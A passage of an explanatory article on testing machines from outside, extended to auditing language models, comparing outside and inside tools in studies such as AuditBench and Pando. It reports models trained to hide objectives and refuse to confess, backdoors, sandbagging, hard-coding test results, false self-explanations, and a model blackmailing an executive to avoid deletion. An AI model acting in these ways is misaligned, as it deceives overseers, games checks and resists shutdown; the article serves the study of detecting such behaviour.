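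With two copies in the same state, the experimenter can press a on one and b on the other. The outputs are 1 and 0 for state 1, 0 and 0 for state 2, and 0 and 1 for state 3. Gallup's pollsters could not do the same with their questions about Clinton and Gore because they had no second copy of each respondent.

The method extends to larger machines, provided that for every pair of states some sequence of buttons gives different outputs. The experimenter takes a fresh copy, picks any two states it could still be in, and presses the sequence that distinguishes them. Any output rules out at least one of the two, so identifying the state of a machine with n possible states takes at most n − 1 copies.

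Some differences in mechanism never show in behaviour. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, give the example of a one-state machine and a two-state machine that both always output 0. No experiment on any number of copies can tell them apart. Calude and colleagues prove that every machine has a smallest equivalent, which is unique except for the names of its states. At best, then, behaviour reveals this smallest equivalent, and the real machine may be built differently. Such hidden differences can affect later behaviour. The tiny networks with weights of 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1 gave identical answers at first, but different ones after further training.

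### Machines with a password

Usually the experimenter doesn't know the machine's design either. If the machine could have any number of states, no finite experiment can identify it. After 1,000 presses that all gave 0, the machine may always output 0, or it may count the presses and output 1 on the 1,001st. Testing many copies doesn't help, because the first 1 could always come later than the end of the longest test on any of them.

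Even with a limit on size, the search can take far too long. Moore described a machine that works like a combination lock and shows nothing unusual until someone enters the right sequence. Ten buttons and a 20-digit password give 10²⁰ possible sequences. A million copies, each trying 1,000 sequences a second, would need about 3,200 years to try them all. Adding one digit to the password would require ten times as many copies to finish in the same time.

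In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviours in it that no feasible amount of outside testing would find. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might be able to work out what triggers those behaviours.

### What a reset is worth

Many machines are much easier to learn than a combination lock. In 1987, Dana Angluin published a method for reconstructing an unknown machine using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of states. The learner can return the machine to its starting state at any time. It also has a teacher that checks each proposed reconstruction and, if the reconstruction is wrong, gives a sequence on which it fails.

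The learner collects sequences of button presses that might lead to different states. To compare two sequences, it resets the machine and enters the first followed by a short test, then resets the machine again and enters the second followed by the same test. If the test outputs differ, the sequences lead to different states. When its records are complete enough to describe a whole machine, the learner proposes that machine to the teacher. Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed.

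Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed in 1993 how to manage without the reset. Their learner uses a *homing sequence*, a series of button presses whose outputs identify the state the machine ends in. For the machine with three states, one press of either button is enough, because the machine always ends in state 1. The starting state may be permanently lost, but the experimenter knows the current state and can continue from there.

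The learner has to discover the homing sequence as it goes, and it keeps separate records for each output the sequence can produce, so it needs more tests. The method also assumes that the machine can always return to every state. If one button breaks the machine permanently, a learner with a single machine and no reset can find this out only once, whereas a learner with a reset can press the button and carry on. *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) describes methods that need less interaction than earlier ones, but they also rely on a reset.

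Resets do not solve the password problem. A learner that has tried a few thousand sequences on the combination lock will propose a machine that always outputs 0, and only the teacher can point out the one sequence on which this is wrong. Researchers testing a real model have no such teacher, so they may learn that their description was wrong only when the model does something unexpected in use.

### Where language models differ from Moore's machines

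If a model has fixed weights and no outside memory, its state is its context, which the experimenter can read and copy. The experimenter therefore doesn't face Moore's puzzle about the unknown starting state, but still doesn't know how the model responds to contexts nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. This number limits the size of the machine, as the theory requires, but it is far too large to be useful.

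In practice, the search is easier than this number suggests, because language models usually respond in similar ways to similar prompts, whereas a machine of Moore's kind can do anything in a state nobody has visited. But training can create exceptions. The copies of GPT-4.1 that learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes looked harmless until the prompt mentioned a class.

Language models can also describe themselves. An honest description could save an investigator thousands of tests, while a false one could mislead the investigation. A model may also recognise that it is being investigated. Moore's theorems cover none of this, so researchers have tested it by planting secrets in models and asking other researchers to find them.

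### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even where users would not want the result, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the secret then tried to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams succeeded and the fourth failed.

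The fourth team's failure is weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it seems. The team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data could reveal the objective without any study of the model's internal activity. It was also the only team with restricted access, and another might have succeeded.

The same people can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can begin each investigation with no memory of the last. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of inventing citations. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team then trained the copies not to confess, using two methods, one of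 which made them less likely to confess than the other did. There were 56 models in all.

The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the team counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
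| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work without looking inside the model. In the second and third rows, the model is no longer writing as the assistant, and it may reveal things it has learned not to admit as the assistant. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that look inside it helped. When the model had to write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15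 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

Tools that look inside the model helped with some models. On the copies trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With chat alone, the investigator found one of these copies' scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 investigations. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, showed features related to government and regulation, and with this hint the investigator succeeded in eight of 16. But two of the tools that work from outside the model led to success in 15 of 16.

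On the more stubborn models, the investigator did slightly worse with tools for examining a model's internals than with chat alone. On the stubborn models that had learned from conversations, the success rate averaged only 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The tools compared in these figures differ in more than their kind of access. Several of the inside tools recorded activity during 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the hidden behaviour. The best outside tools had another model write varied prompts, guided by hints from the investigator, so some of their advantage may come from better prompts. Continuing texts also worked best on the copies that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, leading to success in more than 80% of investigations. An unwanted behaviour that arose by accident would not come with such documents.

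Investigators could not always use the evidence found inside a model. One model faked its solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Human investigators can struggle too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed classified one of five correctly using prompts and internal probes, and two of five once it could also train the models.

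### When the model explains itself falsely

If a model will reveal its secret when asked in the right way, a tool for examining its internals can look useful merely because it suggests what to ask. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this confound in *Pando* by controlling what models said about themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, brand and horsepower. Each copy followed its own rule based on one to four of the facts. A third also learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation.

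An AI investigator saw ten decisions made by a copy, usually along with the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule the copy seemed to be following. Another model then used that rule to predict the copy's other decisions.

| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | Accuracy: no explanation | Accuracy: true explanation | Accuracy: false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
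| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (inside) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder (inside) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (inside) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| A program that tries small decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision. It improved predictions by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and false explanations had little effect on that improvement. When the model explained its real rule, reading the explanation worked better than any tool based on the model's internals.

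The last row is for a program that has no access to the model's internals. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten decisions and lets them vote on new cases. It came within about three points of relevance patching in every column and almost matched it where explanations were false. Its advantage was that it searched only small decision trees, the form the rule was known to have. Moore's theory calls for this kind of limit. Nobody knows what form the rules of a commercial model take.

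Seeing more of the model's decisions also partly made up for not seeing inside it. With only three decisions to learn from, the investigator gained about ten points from relevance patching when the model gave no explanation or a false one. That gain shrank as the number of decisions grew towards 50. *Pando* probably understates what outside experiments can do, because it chose the cases at random. An experimenter who could choose the cases would copy one and change only the car's colour, then only its brand, and so on. Ten such changes would show which facts could alter that decision by themselves, though the list might differ for another case.

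Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any inside tool can add for the best possible investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case already provide. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If behaviour is already enough to predict the decision with certainty, the gain is zero, however much the tool reveals about the mechanism. This limit applies to prediction, and someone who wants to repair the model may need to know the mechanism even when its decisions are perfectly predictable.

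Most of the tools that look inside the model failed because they measured the wrong thing. A tool can accurately show that a model has registered a car's colour without showing that the colour affects the decision. The *logit lens*, for example, reads a model's intermediate activity as if the model were about to write its next word. About 47% of the variation in its scores came from which fact it was scoring, and only about 2% from whether the model's rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%.

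### Test models damaged by their training

The logit lens may be worth testing again, because Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had made the *Pando* models worse at ordinary conversation. Some models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked for them, which also puts methods that study the models from outside at a disadvantage.

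Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models to follow the same rules by a method that did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with hidden habits, its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. These are only correlations, and the 19 models covered only three habits, but they suggest that a tool's failure on a damaged model is weak evidence that it would fail on an undamaged one.

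Planted secrets can also make tools that examine a model's internals look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity, whereas a behaviour that emerged over a long training run might be spread more widely. The comparisons so far are therefore a better guide to finding planted secrets than to finding any problems a commercial model may have.

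### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the opposite case, in which the researcher can see the whole mechanism. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, based on a reconstruction of all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The simulation was accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They then tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how the chip works.

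Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong after damage to it. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 stopped some games but not others. Transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and one game may need a circuit that another doesn't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

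Recording the transistors was just as misleading. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of which regions influence which others detected some real connections, but not the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers.

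Jonas and Kording concede that their methods were routine and that brains are not microprocessors. They reply that when methods fail on a simple, fully recorded machine, researchers need to show that the methods work before relying on them for a brain. A more important difficulty for research on AI seems to be that Jonas and Kording could see everything inside the chip but had little control over what it did. Their simulation was too slow for playing the games, so they studied only how three games started up. They suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

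Language models are easier to study in this respect, because a researcher can give copies of a model two prompts that differ in one word and compare their internal activity. The microprocessor study is therefore more a warning against relying on internal recordings without good behavioural experiments than an argument that looking inside is useless. It also shows that researchers can predict a system's behaviour without understanding it. The reconstruction reproduced everything the chip did, just as a model's weights reproduce its replies, but having either one does not explain how the system works.

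### Which questions each kind of evidence can answer

Explanations of how language models work internally are still partial. Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their diagrams of how a model reached an answer gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams covered only a small fraction of the mechanism.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was no longer concentrating on complete explanations of how models work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting intentions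 that a model does not write down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

The team has not concluded that studying behaviour is enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Resampling a chain of thought will miss more as models write down less of their reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

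Which evidence a researcher needs depends on the question. For the model that blackmails an executive to avoid deletion, the options look roughly like this:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the model blackmail in this situation? | Repeated runs |
| Does the threat of deletion cause the blackmail? | Copies with and without the threat in their emails |
| Does a survival motive that it never writes down play a part? | Internal activity, and the effect of changing it |
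| Would a secret password make it behave much worse? | Testing, if the password is short or easy to guess; otherwise perhaps internal activity, with no guarantee |
| What will it do in a situation unlike any that researchers have tried? | Neither kind alone; behaviour in varied situations and a partly understood mechanism can support a forecast |

The third question needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose a tool finds a pattern of activity that seems to represent a wish to survive. The pattern might only show that the model has read the email about its deletion. To find out whether the pattern affects the decision to blackmail, the researcher can suppress it in some copies, make an equally large random change in others, leave the rest unchanged, and count how many in each group choose blackmail.
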